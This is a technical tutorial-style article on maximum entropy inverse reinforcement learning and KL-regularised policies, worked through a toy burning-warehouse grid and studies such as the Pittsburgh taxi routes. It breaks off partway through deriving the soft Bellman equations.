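# Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and the KL-regularised policy objective

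## What problem does inverse reinforcement learning solve, and why is its answer ambiguous?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what reward an agent is pursuing from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward, which is a number scoring each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward.

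Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced maximum entropy IRL in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The method converts a set of demonstrations into a probability distribution over whole courses of behaviour, in which higher-reward courses are more probable. In *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Peschl (2021) trained an agent on both a hand-written reward and one learned from demonstrations, hoping the agent would pursue its assigned goal while following norms that people had demonstrated but nobody had written down. Training on both rewards, plus a bonus for randomness, amounts to maximising the hand-written reward minus a penalty for departing from the maximum-entropy distribution. The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

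### Why infer a reward at all

People who write a reward function by hand tend to omit what they take for granted. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the example of highway driving. A driver balances following distance, pedestrians, the curb, speed and perhaps a mild preference for the middle lane, and a reward for driving would need a weight on each. Abbeel and Ng could both drive but did not believe they could write that reward. They wrote that, in practice, people often adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Their work with robots and conversations with engineers in industry had persuaded them that this difficulty was a significant barrier to using reinforcement learning more widely. An aim is often easy to state in English (a driver's true reward might be "personal happiness") but hard to express as a function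 of the situations a learning algorithm can distinguish.

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a reward for merging onto a congested freeway. An action earns plus one if it reduces the speed difference between two cars near the junction and minus one if it increases it. This reward covers matching the speed of the traffic but not keeping a safe distance from the cars ahead and behind, so the designer has to go back and tune it. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) gives the examples of a robot arm that should grasp safely and a language model that should stay polite. In both cases, it is very hard to write a reward that no undesirable behaviour could maximise.

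This problem is severe for social norms, because people follow them out of habit and don't think to list them. Peschl's test case is a burning warehouse. The robot is rewarded for spending time on one tile, which stands for any assigned task, such as calling the fire department. Lost workers wander the building and escape only if the robot reaches them, but the reward doesn't include saving them. Peschl concedes that a designer could, in theory, have written a reward for saving people, so the example illustrates the problem but is not a hard instance of it.

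Abbeel and Ng objected to copying the demonstrators' actions directly, without a reward, because blindly following an expert's path fails on a highway, where the traffic is different each time. Arora and Doshi add that a slight change in the environment, such as a new level of noise, can make a copied policy useless while the reward still applies. In the norms case, Peschl's demonstrators headed for the workers and neglected the goal tile, so a perfect copy of them would never do the robot's job. A designer can combine rewards by adding them, which is simpler than combining two sets of copied actions.

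### A robot, a goal tile and a worker

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′|s,a) of each next state s′ given the present state s and action a, a distribution over starting states, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the past affects the next state only through the present one.

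A small version of Peschl's warehouse can be worked through by hand. Three tiles lie in a row. A worker waits on the left tile, the robot starts in the middle, and the goal tile is on the right. The robot can move left (L) or right (R), and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. An episode lasts three actions. The robot helps the worker the first time it steps onto the left tile. The state must therefore record both the robot's position and whether the worker is still waiting. If it recorded only the position, the reward for stepping left would depend on earlier events, violating the Markov property.

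A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. This grid has eight.

| Actions | Tiles reached | Steps on goal tile | Workers helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLL | left, left, left | 0 | 1 |
| LLR | left, left, middle | 0 | 1 |
| LRL | left, middle, left | 0 | 1 |
| LRR | left, middle, goal | 1 | 1 |
| RLL | goal, middle, left | 1 | 1 |
| RLR | goal, middle, goal | 2 | 0 |
| RRL | goal, goal, middle | 2 | 0 |
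| RRR | goal, goal, goal | 3 | 0 |

A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. Together with the dynamics it fixes the probability of every trajectory:

π(τ) = P(s₀) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

Moves in the small grid always succeed, so π(τ) is the product of three action probabilities. A robot that tosses a fair coin at each step gives each trajectory a probability of 1/8. A robot that goes left with probability 0.9 at each step produces LLL with probability 0.9³, or 0.729.

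The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards, Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ), where each step's reward is multiplied by one more factor of γ than the step before. The task reward r₀ gives one point for each action that ends on the goal tile. RRR has a return of 3 without discounting, and of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 with γ = 0.9. Episodes this short need no discount, so the grid uses γ = 1. The best policy under r₀ alone goes right three times, and the worker stays in the fire.

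### Entropy and KL divergence

The entropy of a distribution p, H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x), measures how random it is. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. If the robot's first move is left or right with equal probability, the entropy of that move is ln 2, about 0.693. If the robot goes left with probability 0.9, the entropy falls to −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), about 0.325.

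The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

KL(π||p) = Σ π(x) ln [π(x)/p(x)]

The KL divergence KL(π||p) is the average, under π, of ln π minus ln p, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. If π goes left with probability 0.9 and p is a fair coin, then KL(π||p) = 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, about 0.368, while KL(p||π) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), about 0.511. The order matters because the average is over the first distribution. A robot that always goes left has a divergence of 0.693 from the coin, but the coin's divergence from the robot is infinite, because the coin sometimes goes right and the robot has zero probability of doing so.

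The asymmetry matters when an algorithm minimises the divergence. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, describe a target distribution with two separate peaks. The distribution being adjusted concentrates on one peak if it comes first in the formula and averages over both if it comes second. In Peschl's objective the agent's distribution comes first, so the divergence is large when the agent does things that are very improbable under the norm distribution, and much smaller when it settles on one of several things that are common under it.

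### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem of extracting a reward function from optimal behaviour in an MDP. They considered settings where the whole policy is known and, more realistically, where only a finite set of trajectories is observed. They found that in both settings a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. They called this degeneracy.

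The simplest example of this ambiguity is a reward of zero everywhere. All eight trajectories in the grid then return zero, so whatever the demonstrator did was optimal. A constant reward of five points per step has the same effect because every episode lasts three steps. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the observation to a 1998 paper by Russell and note that the ambiguity remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, so more data of the same kind would not remove it.

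Even after the zero reward is discarded, the remaining candidates disagree with one another. Suppose a demonstrator always fetches the worker and then goes to the goal tile (LRR), and suppose the reward is a points for each step on the goal tile plus b points for helping. LRR returns a + b, and its main rival, RRR, returns 3a, so LRR is optimal, possibly in a tie, for every pair with a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 2a. The rewards (a = 1, b = 2.5) and (a = 1, b = 1000) both qualify, and in this grid both lead to the same best behaviour. But if the worker were further away, so that fetching them meant giving up five steps on the goal tile, the robot would fetch them only under the second reward. The demonstrations therefore can't distinguish a person who would give up two steps for a colleague but not three from one who would give up hundreds, and that difference is most of what matters to someone trying to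 learn a norm.

Ng and Russell broke the tie by preferring the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from the suboptimal ones. A simple version in the grid caps a and b at 1 and maximises the smallest gap between the demonstrated return and any worse one. This gives a = 1/3 and b = 1, so helping is worth exactly three steps on the goal tile. The answer is definite, but this exchange rate comes from the tie-break, not from anything the demonstrator revealed.

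### Matching the expert without knowing the reward

Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can do as well as the expert without resolving this ambiguity. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s,a) = w·φ(s,a), where φ lists the features and w lists the unknown weights. In the grid, the two features are "this step ends on the goal tile" and "this step reaches the waiting worker", and the last two columns of the table give their totals. A policy's expected feature counts, μ(π), are the averages of these discounted totals over its trajectories. Because the reward is linear in the features, the policy's expected return is w·μ(π).

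The guarantee follows in one line. Let μ_E be the expert's feature counts, and suppose the learner's counts lie within a distance ε of them. Then

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The first step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The second uses the convention that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most one, which keeps the length ‖w‖ at or below one. The bound holds for every such w, so the learner doesn't need to find the right one.

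Abbeel and Ng's algorithm repeatedly finds the reward weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. When the margin drops below ε, some mixture of the collected policies matches the expert's feature counts to within ε. The agent runs this mixture by picking one policy at random at the start of each episode and following it throughout. Abbeel and Ng stated explicitly that the weights found along the way need not be the expert's.

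If the true reward contains something that no combination of the features captures, the theorem allows the loss to grow in proportion to the size of the missing part. When the features record only position, for example, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the learned policy will follow a norm about noise. The number of demonstrations that suffices is also large, at least 2k/(ε(1−γ))² × ln(2k/δ) for k features, a tolerance of ε and a failure probability of δ. With two features, γ = 0.9, a 5% chance of failure, and a tolerance of 1 where returns can reach 10, that comes to about 1,750 demonstrations. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer may be enough in practice. Peschl used ten, with a neural network in place of hand-picked features, so the case for that method can't rest on this theorem.

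Feature matching also doesn't determine which behaviour to adopt. RLL and LRR both give one step on the goal tile and one worker helped, though one robot reaches the worker at once and the other leaves them until last. The ambiguity grows when the demonstrators are inconsistent. If they average 1.5 steps on the goal tile and 0.5 workers helped, an even mixture of RRR and LLL matches those counts, but so does an even mixture of RLR and LRR, or any blend of the two mixtures. Ziebart and colleagues criticised the approach because imperfect behaviour requires mixtures of policies, many mixtures satisfy the matching condition, and the method provides no way to choose between them.

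Although the two mixtures have identical feature counts, the choice between them matters for a KL penalty. The trajectory LRR, in which the robot helps the worker and then gets on with its job, has probability zero under the first mixture and one half under the second. A robot that always followed LRR would therefore have an infinite divergence from the first mixture but a divergence of only ln 2 from the second.

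The rival remedy at the time was maximum margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich published in 2006. It fits a reward under which the demonstrations beat the alternatives by a clear margin, using an explicit measure of how far the learned policy disagrees with the demonstrator. Ziebart and colleagues pointed out that this method has a drawback when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than everything else. The inconsistent demonstrators above are such a case, because their average is optimal only when both feature weights are zero. Ziebart and colleagues instead kept the matching condition and chose the distribution with the greatest entropy among all those that satisfy it.

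## How does maximum entropy turn demonstrations into a distribution over trajectories?

Ziebart and colleagues took their rule for choosing among the matching distributions from statistical physics. In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957), the physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that someone who knows only a few facts about an uncertain quantity should adopt the highest-entropy distribution consistent with those facts. He called this choice "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Holmes explains in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* that Jaynes considered equal probabilities the least prejudiced choice when there is no information, and thought that when there is some, an inference should use all of it and nothing else.

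### The case for the most random distribution

An even mixture of RRR and LLL matches the averages of the inconsistent demonstrators in the small grid (1.5 steps on the goal tile and 0.5 workers helped). But it also assigns zero probability to helping the worker and then returning to the goal tile, and the averages contain no evidence that demonstrators never do this. The mixture has an entropy of 0.693. The maximum-entropy distribution with the same averages has an entropy of 2.010, close to the uniform distribution's ln 8 (2.079), which is the highest possible.

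A counting argument, which Graham Wallis suggested to Jaynes in 1962, leads to the same rule without using the idea of information. Suppose someone scatters 20 tokens at random over the eight trajectories, each token worth a probability of 1/20, and keeps only the results that match the two averages. Ten tokens on RRR and ten on LLL can arise in 184,756 ways. The allocation 2, 2, 1, 3, 2, 3, 2, 5 (from LLL down to RRR, in the order of the earlier table) also matches the averages and can arise in roughly 35 trillion ways. As the number of tokens grows, the matching allocation that can arise in the most ways approaches the maximum-entropy distribution.

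Both arguments concern what an observer should believe, which depends on the features somebody chose to record. If half the demonstrators followed RRR and the other half LLL, an observer who knew only the two averages would still give LRR a probability of 13%, although nobody followed it. The randomness in the distribution comes partly from variation in the demonstrators' behaviour and partly from the observer's ignorance, and the formula doesn't separate the two.

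### From matched averages to exponential weights

Let φ(τ) be the feature totals of a trajectory τ and μ_E the average totals in the demonstrations. In a deterministic world, where each action has one possible result, the problem is to choose the probabilities p(τ) that maximise the entropy −Σ p(τ) ln p(τ). The average feature totals under p must match those in the demonstrations, Σ p(τ) φ(τ) = μ_E, and the probabilities must sum to one.

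The standard technique for maximising under conditions is to attach a multiplier to each condition and add everything into a single expression, the Lagrangian. With θ as the list of multipliers for the features and η as the multiplier for the sum, it is

L = −Σ p(τ) ln p(τ) + θ·[Σ p(τ) φ(τ) − μ_E] + η [Σ p(τ) − 1]

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each p(τ) is zero:

−ln p(τ) − 1 + θ·φ(τ) + η = 0

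Solving for p(τ) gives exp(θ·φ(τ)) times a constant, exp(η − 1), which is the same for every trajectory. The probabilities must sum to one, and that fixes the constant:

p(τ) = exp(θ·φ(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·φ(τ′)) over all trajectories τ′

Z is the partition function, a name from statistical physics. Entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear, so only one distribution that satisfies them has maximum entropy.

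The multipliers are reward weights, even though the original problem did not include a reward. The sum θ·φ(τ) weights the trajectory's features, and Abbeel and Ng assumed the same form for the true reward. If f(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a) is the learned reward for one step, then θ·φ(τ) is the total reward over the trajectory. Two trajectories with equal total reward are equally probable, and each extra point of reward multiplies the probability by e, about 2.72. Each multiplier is also the rate at which the maximum entropy falls as the required average of its feature rises.

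For the inconsistent demonstrators, the two matching conditions can be solved exactly. Both weights are ln √3, or about 0.549, and Z is 22.392.

| Trajectories | Total learned reward | Exponential of the reward | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLL, LLR, LRL | 0.549 | 1.732 | 0.077 |
| LRR, RLL | 1.099 | 3.000 | 0.134 |
| RLR, RRL | 1.099 | 3.000 | 0.134 |
| RRR | 1.648 | 5.196 | 0.232 |

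The older methods could learn little from these demonstrators, whereas maximum entropy assigns positive weights to both the goal tile and the worker. The best trajectory under the learned reward is RRR, which leaves the worker in the fire, but under the distribution the worker gets help half the time. An ordinary reinforcement learner that maximised the learned reward would therefore never help, even though the demonstrators did so in half their episodes. This is one reason to use the whole distribution, which preserves the demonstrators' habits, as the standard for an agent's behaviour.

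Maximum entropy also provides a way to infer the earlier demonstrator's exchange rate between work and rescue, which previously could not be determined. Under the exponential formula, the difference in reward between two trajectories equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If people choose LRR four times as often as RRR, then helping is worth two goal steps plus ln 4. This inference assumes that people deviate from the best course with exactly the probabilities the formula gives. If they don't, the inferred exchange rate will be wrong.

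If the demonstrators are perfectly consistent and always follow LRR, no finite weights reproduce the averages. The fit keeps improving as both weights go to infinity, and the probability approaches an equal split between LRR and RLL, which have the same features. A penalty on large weights keeps them finite. Ziebart and colleagues used an optimisation method that has roughly the same effect.

Z can also be infinite when episodes have no fixed length. With two actions at every step, the number of paths can double with each step, so a penalty of less than ln 2 (about 0.693) per step may not shrink the exponentials fast enough for the sum to converge. Ziebart and colleagues note that Z can be infinite even when every reward is negative. Z stays finite with a fixed number of steps or discounted rewards.

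The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the same exponential formula. Its introduction to the method loosely describes a search for a distribution over reward functions. Its equations, like those in the 2008 paper, maximise entropy over trajectories and yield a single set of reward weights.

### Fitting the weights

Outside small examples, nobody can solve the matching conditions by hand. A more practical approach starts from the exponential formula and searches for the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is

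ℓ(θ) = θ·μ_E − ln Z(θ)

The derivative of ln Z(θ) is the average of φ(τ) under the model, because differentiating each exponential brings down a factor of φ(τ) and dividing by Z turns the exponentials into probabilities. The gradient of ℓ is therefore

∇ℓ(θ) = μ_E − Σ p(τ) φ(τ)

This gradient is the demonstrated feature counts minus the expected ones. It is zero exactly when the counts match, so the most likely weights are the maximum-entropy weights, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about matching the expert's return still applies. The second derivative of ln Z is the covariance matrix of the feature counts, which is positive semidefinite. Minimising −ℓ is therefore a convex problem when the dynamics are deterministic, and gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

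We can work through one step of the search by hand if we reduce the grid to three trajectories, LLL (no goal steps, one worker helped), LRR (one goal step, one worker helped) and RLR (two goal steps, no workers helped). Suppose ten demonstrations contain one LLL, eight LRR and one RLR. They average 1.0 goal steps and 0.9 workers helped. With both weights at zero, each trajectory has a probability of 1/3, so the model's averages are 1.0 and 0.667. The gradient is the demonstrations' averages minus the model's, or (0, 0.233). With a step size of one, the goal weight stays at zero and the helping weight rises to 0.233.

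LLL and LRR now have a probability of 0.358 each, and RLR has 0.284. The average log-probability of the demonstrations has improved from −1.099 to −1.050. The model's averages are now 0.925 goal steps and 0.716 workers helped, so the next gradient is (0.075, 0.184) and the goal weight starts to rise too. The goal count matched at first only because LLL and RLR balanced each other, and raising the helping weight disturbed that balance. The search converges to a goal weight of ln 8 (2.08) and a helping weight of twice that, where the model reproduces the demonstrated proportions of one, eight and one.

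### Computing the averages without listing every path

The gradient depends on the expected feature counts, which can be computed by enumerating every trajectory. But with two actions per step, the number of trajectories doubles at every step, from eight in the grid to about 10¹⁵ in a 50-step episode. Ziebart and colleagues avoided the enumeration by working backwards from the end of the episode and then forwards from the start.

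The backward pass computes a value for each state, which is the same sum as Z but taken only over the paths that continue from that state. A state with no steps left has a value of 1. Otherwise, each action's value is the exponential of its immediate reward, multiplied by the value of the state it leads to, and the state's value is the sum of its actions' values. Dividing an action's value by the state's value gives the probability of taking that action.

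In the grid, with both weights at 0.549, the state where the robot is on the goal tile, the worker is still waiting and two steps are left has a value of 8.196. Moving right from the start earns one goal step and leads to this state, so its value is 1.732 × 8.196 = 14.196. Moving left earns the helping reward and leads to a state with value 4.732, so its value is 1.732 × 4.732 = 8.196. These sum to the starting state's value, 22.392, which is the partition function computed earlier. The robot moves left first with probability 8.196/22.392, or 0.366.

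The forward pass then starts from the initial state and computes the probability that the robot is in each state after each move. The probability of being on the goal tile is 0.634 after one move, 0.366 after two and 0.5 after three, which add up to the required 1.5 goal steps. The amount of computation grows with the number of states, actions and steps, not with the number of paths. In this example, the action probabilities depend on how many steps remain. The published algorithm instead computes one set after the last backward step and uses it at every step to approximate an episode with no fixed end.

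### Label bias

Earlier probabilistic models for IRL assigned probability one action at a time. They made an action's probability proportional to exp(Q*), where Q* is the total reward of the best path that starts with that action. Ziebart and colleagues drew a small map to show how their model differs. Three routes of equal reward lead from A to B. Routes 1 and 2 share a first road and then split, while route 3 is separate from the start.

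Under maximum entropy, each route has a probability of one third. In the action-by-action model, the driver at A faces two roads whose best continuations are equally good, so each road has a probability of one half. Routes 1 and 2 share one of these roads until it forks, so each has a probability of one quarter, while route 3 has a probability of one half. For the return trip from B to A, the same model gives the three routes different probabilities. Researchers who work on sequence models call this effect label bias. It arises because the model divides probability between routes only at the junction where they diverge, so routes through areas with many junctions receive less. Under the action-by-action model, the highest-reward route may not be the most probable.

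The same effect would appear in a KL penalty. A driver who always took route 1 or always took route 3 would have a divergence of ln 3 (1.10) from the maximum-entropy distribution. Against the action-by-action distribution, the divergence would be ln 4 (1.39) for the route 1 driver and ln 2 (0.69) for the route 3 driver, although neither behaves worse than the other.

Maximum entropy also has a weakness here, because it counts routes. It gives the shared road a probability of two thirds only because the road later forks. If routes 1 and 2 differ only in passing a traffic island on the left or the right, most people would call them one route, and a probability of one half looks more sensible. The map doesn't show which differences between routes matter to the driver, so neither model can account for them.

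### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

In their 2008 study, Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS traces they collected from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. The traces covered more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They represented the road network as a deterministic MDP with over 300,000 states, one per road segment, and 900,000 actions, one per possible transition at an intersection. After splitting the traces into about 13,000 trips, they discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the rest and kept 7,403 trips for testing. Each route had 22 features, which counted its miles by road type, speed and number of lanes, and its turns by kind.

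Each model predicted the route of a test trip given the trip's start and end. The table shows the average share of distance on which the prediction matched the driver's route, the share of trips where at least 90% of the distance matched, and the average log-probability the model gave to the driver's route.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips with 90% match | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
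| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Action by action | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action by action, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Ziebart and colleagues report that the maximum-entropy model's advantage is statistically significant on every measure. Most of the gain in distance matched over fastest-route prediction comes from learning the drivers' preferences by any method, since the action-by-action weights already reach 77.74% and maximum entropy adds only about one percentage point. Its advantage in log-probability is larger. The difference of 1.06 means the model made the drivers' actual routes about 2.9 times as probable, on geometric average. The log-probability comparison matters more for a method that goes on to use the whole distribution.

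A distribution over routes also allows inferences that a single best route doesn't. Ziebart and colleagues used Bayes' theorem to infer a driver's destination from the first part of a trip. A destination becomes less probable if the partial route would be a very inefficient way to reach it.

### A correction to the original algorithm

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the published algorithm doesn't always compute the expected feature counts of the published formula. Ziebart confirmed to them that it is approximate. Their proof uses a world in which every action sends the agent to a state chosen uniformly at random. The forward pass then gives every state the same frequency whatever the reward is. The 2008 formula for random worlds, however, still multiplies each trajectory's probability by the exponential of its reward.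 With two states worth ln 3 and zero, it puts the agent in the first state three quarters of the time, and the algorithm puts it there half the time. (No policy could achieve three quarters in such a world, which is a fault in the formula that only random outcomes expose.)

Snoswell and colleagues wrote an exact version. It splits each path at a given step and recursively computes the sums for the parts before and after. To handle demonstrations of different lengths, they also padded the short ones with a dummy state that earns no reward. This made the computation about ten times faster on a small problem and about a hundred times faster on a larger one.

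They compared the versions on FrozenLake, a 16-state grid with slippery ice, using 50 demonstrations and 50 repetitions. They measured error as the value lost by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true one. The exact algorithm had an average error of 55.2, against 634.0 for the 2008 algorithm and 596.7 for the 2010 revision by Ziebart and colleagues. Its learned reward also made the demonstrations far more probable, with a log-likelihood of −133 against −336 and −365.

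Snoswell and colleagues compared the algorithms on taxi trips from Porto, Portugal, training on 13,551 trips over a network of 292,604 road segments and testing on 5,808. The original 2008 algorithm did even worse by comparison here, predicting routes much worse than both the exact algorithm and a rule that always picks the shortest route. The Pittsburgh model had comfortably beaten fastest-route prediction. One possible reason for the difference is that Ziebart and colleagues fitted the weights over a limited class of reasonably good routes, chosen partly for speed, and so may have avoided the sums that went wrong in Porto. Neither study tests this. The derivation for deterministic worlds is unaffected, but results that rely on code copied from the 2008 listing deserve some suspicion.

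### Replacing the base distribution

Maximising entropy is the same as minimising a KL divergence. If u is the uniform distribution over N trajectories, then

H(p) = ln N − KL(p||u)

The maximum-entropy distribution therefore matches the demonstrations while staying as close as possible to u. In the grid, with the inconsistent demonstrators, it is only 0.069 away from u. A robot that tosses a fair coin at every step in the grid also produces u, so the base is uniform over choices as well as trajectories. Snoswell and colleagues derived this form of the model for worlds with random outcomes too, using the world's transition probabilities as the base.

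Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put a different distribution in the place of u. They start from Q, the trajectory distribution of a baseline policy that the designer chooses, and minimise KL(p||Q) while requiring the feature counts to match only within a small tolerance. The same Lagrangian argument gives

p(τ) = Q(τ) exp(θ·φ(τ)) / Z(θ)

The tolerance becomes a penalty on the size of the weights, which also handles the perfectly consistent demonstrator. Snoswell and colleagues note that this model is the same as the maximum-entropy model if all trajectories have the same length and the baseline policy picks actions uniformly. When lengths differ, the two models differ. On the three-route map, a driver who chooses by coin toss takes route 3 half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, so using that policy as the baseline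 would restore this split. The dispute over label bias is therefore partly about which base distribution to choose.

Boularias and colleagues wanted a method for robots whose dynamics nobody has modelled. They estimated the gradient from sampled trajectories, weighting each by its probability under the baseline policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The unknown transition probabilities appear in both and cancel, leaving only the action probabilities. On a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states and ten demonstrations, their relative-entropy method and maximum entropy both came close to the expert's performance, though maximum entropy had been given the list of possible next states. On a 50-by-50 grid, where maximum entropy had to rely on an inaccurate learned model of the dynamics, it failed to learn the high reward at the goal and its policy averaged a reward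 of zero. The relative-entropy method recovered a reward similar to the expert's from ten sampled trajectories. That result is evidence that a model of the dynamics is unnecessary, but it doesn't challenge the entropy principle.

The choice of base changes what the learned weights mean. If we replace the fair coin in the inconsistent demonstrators example with a baseline robot that goes right with probability 0.9, solving the matching conditions gives a weight of −1.53 for the goal tile and −0.94 for helping the worker. With the fair coin, both were +0.549. The baseline robot spends 2.6 steps on the goal tile on average, so the goal weight has to be strongly negative to bring that down to 1.5. That penalty alone would make the robot help too often, so the helping weight is negative to compensate. A designer who read the helping weight as a value judgement would wrongly conclude that the demonstrators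 dislike helping, although they help in half their episodes and the baseline robot helps in only 11%.

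## What changes when actions have random outcomes?

The exponential formula was derived for the case where each action has one possible result. But a real robot's wheels can slip, and people can step out of the smoke. A trajectory's probability then depends on both the agent's choices and chance, and a method that learns from trajectories has to separate the two.

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues handled luck by imagining that it was all settled in advance, with one result drawn for every action in every state. For any such draw the world is deterministic, so the exponential formula applies, with a partition function that belongs to that draw. Averaging over all the draws gives a distribution for the random world. Computing this average is generally intractable, so they assumed that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour and that the partition function is the same for every draw.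 What remains is the deterministic formula multiplied by the transition probabilities:

p_f(τ) = P(s₀) × ∏ₜ P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) × exp(Σₜ f(sₜ,aₜ)) / Z

When the learned reward f represents norms, p_f is the norm distribution. The assumption made no difference in Pittsburgh because the model of the road network was deterministic.

### One choice with a gamble in it

Suppose a robot in the warehouse chooses once between a safe route and a dash through the smoke. The safe route has a learned reward of 1. The dash has a reward of 4 if the way is clear and −4 if the robot hits a worker, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The dash's average reward is therefore 0, one less than the safe route's.

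The 2008 formula makes an action's probability proportional to the expected exponential of the reward that follows it. For the safe route, this is e¹, or 2.72. For the dash, it is half of e⁴ plus half of e⁻⁴, or 27.31. The robot therefore dashes with probability 27.31/30.03, about 91%. The collision contributes almost nothing to this figure, because the exponential of any large negative number is close to zero. If the reward for hitting a worker were −400 instead of −4, the robot would still dash 91% of the time.

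The unsimplified average that Ziebart and colleagues started from gives a different answer. If the way is clear, dashing is worth 4 and the other option 1, so the partition function is 57.3 and the robot dashes 95% of the time. If a worker is in the way, dashing is worth −4 and the other option is still worth 1, so the partition function is 2.7 and the robot dashes 0.7% of the time. The average of the two probabilities is 48%. The partition functions differ by a factor of 21, so treating them as equal is a poor approximation here. The 48% is also wrong, because it describes a robot that knows whether the way is clear before it chooses.

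A robot that can't see through the smoke can use only the average rewards, 1 and 0. If it chooses in proportion to their exponentials, it dashes with probability 1/(1 + e), about 27%, compared with 91% under the 2008 formula. The gap depends on the size of the rewards. If a dash were worth 0.5 or −0.5, the 2008 formula would give 29%, so its assumption causes little error when luck changes the total reward by a fraction of a point. Doubling all the original rewards widens the gap, with the 2008 formula giving 99.5% and the averages giving 12%.

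### Why conditioning on success produces optimism

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains where the optimism comes from by treating the choice of actions as statistical inference. He gives each step a yes-or-no variable, which is "yes" with probability equal to the exponential of the step's reward. (This requires rewards no greater than zero, but subtracting the largest reward from all of them ensures that without changing the comparisons.) If the agent picks actions uniformly at random before conditioning on these variables, the distribution of trajectories given a "yes" at every step is exactly p_f.

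In the example, subtracting 4 makes a clear dash certain to get a "yes". The safe route gets a "yes" with probability e⁻³, about 5%, and a collision gets one with probability e⁻⁸, about 0.03%. Suppose 2,000 robots choose by coin toss. Of the 1,000 that take the safe route, about 50 get a "yes". Of the 1,000 that dash, about 500 do, nearly all of which found the way clear. So 91% of the successful robots dashed, but this figure is a bad guide for a robot that has yet to choose.

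Levine also describes the error as assuming that the agent has some control over the world's dynamics, with a penalty for departing from the true ones. Under p_f, a robot that dashes finds the way clear 99.97% of the time. Changing the probability from 50% to 99.97% incurs a KL divergence of 0.69 and raises the average reward of the dash from zero to almost 4. The net gain, 3.31, is the logarithm of the 27.31 above. This is a serious defect if p_f is used as a standard for norms, because dashing through smoke looks acceptable in a distribution where it almost never hurts anyone.

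### Causal entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, criticised the 2008 treatment of random worlds and replaced the entropy it was built on. Causal entropy adds up the randomness of each action given only what the agent has seen by the time it acts:

H(A||S) = E_π[−Σₜ ln π(aₜ|sₜ)]

The restriction is needed because the agent doesn't learn the next state until after it has acted, so future states can't influence earlier actions. Ordinary conditional entropy instead conditions every action on the full sequence of states, including later ones. In the example, the final state reveals what the robot chose, so the conditional entropy of its action is zero whatever its policy. The restriction applies only to random outcomes that haven't happened yet. Once the robot has hit someone, the collision is part of the state, and the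 next action can depend on it.

Maximising the entropy of whole trajectories has a different fault, which is that it gives the agent a bonus for actions with uncertain results. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split this entropy into the causal entropy plus the entropy of the world's transitions, and the bonus comes from the second term. With no rewards, the robot would dash two thirds of the time, because that makes the three possible trajectories equally likely. With the rewards restored, it would dash 42% of the time, even though it knows the correct probabilities.

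| How the robot chooses | Probability of dashing | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 formula | 91% | 0.09 |
| Knows the outcome in advance | 48% | 2.41 |
| Reward plus trajectory entropy | 42% | 0.58 |
| Reward plus causal entropy | 27% | 0.73 |

### The soft Bellman equations

The soft-optimal policy is the one that maximises the expected learned reward plus the causal entropy. Working backwards from the end of the episode gives its form. In the last step, the agent in state s wants action probabilities that maximise

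Σₐ π(a|s) [f(s,a) − ln π(a|s)]

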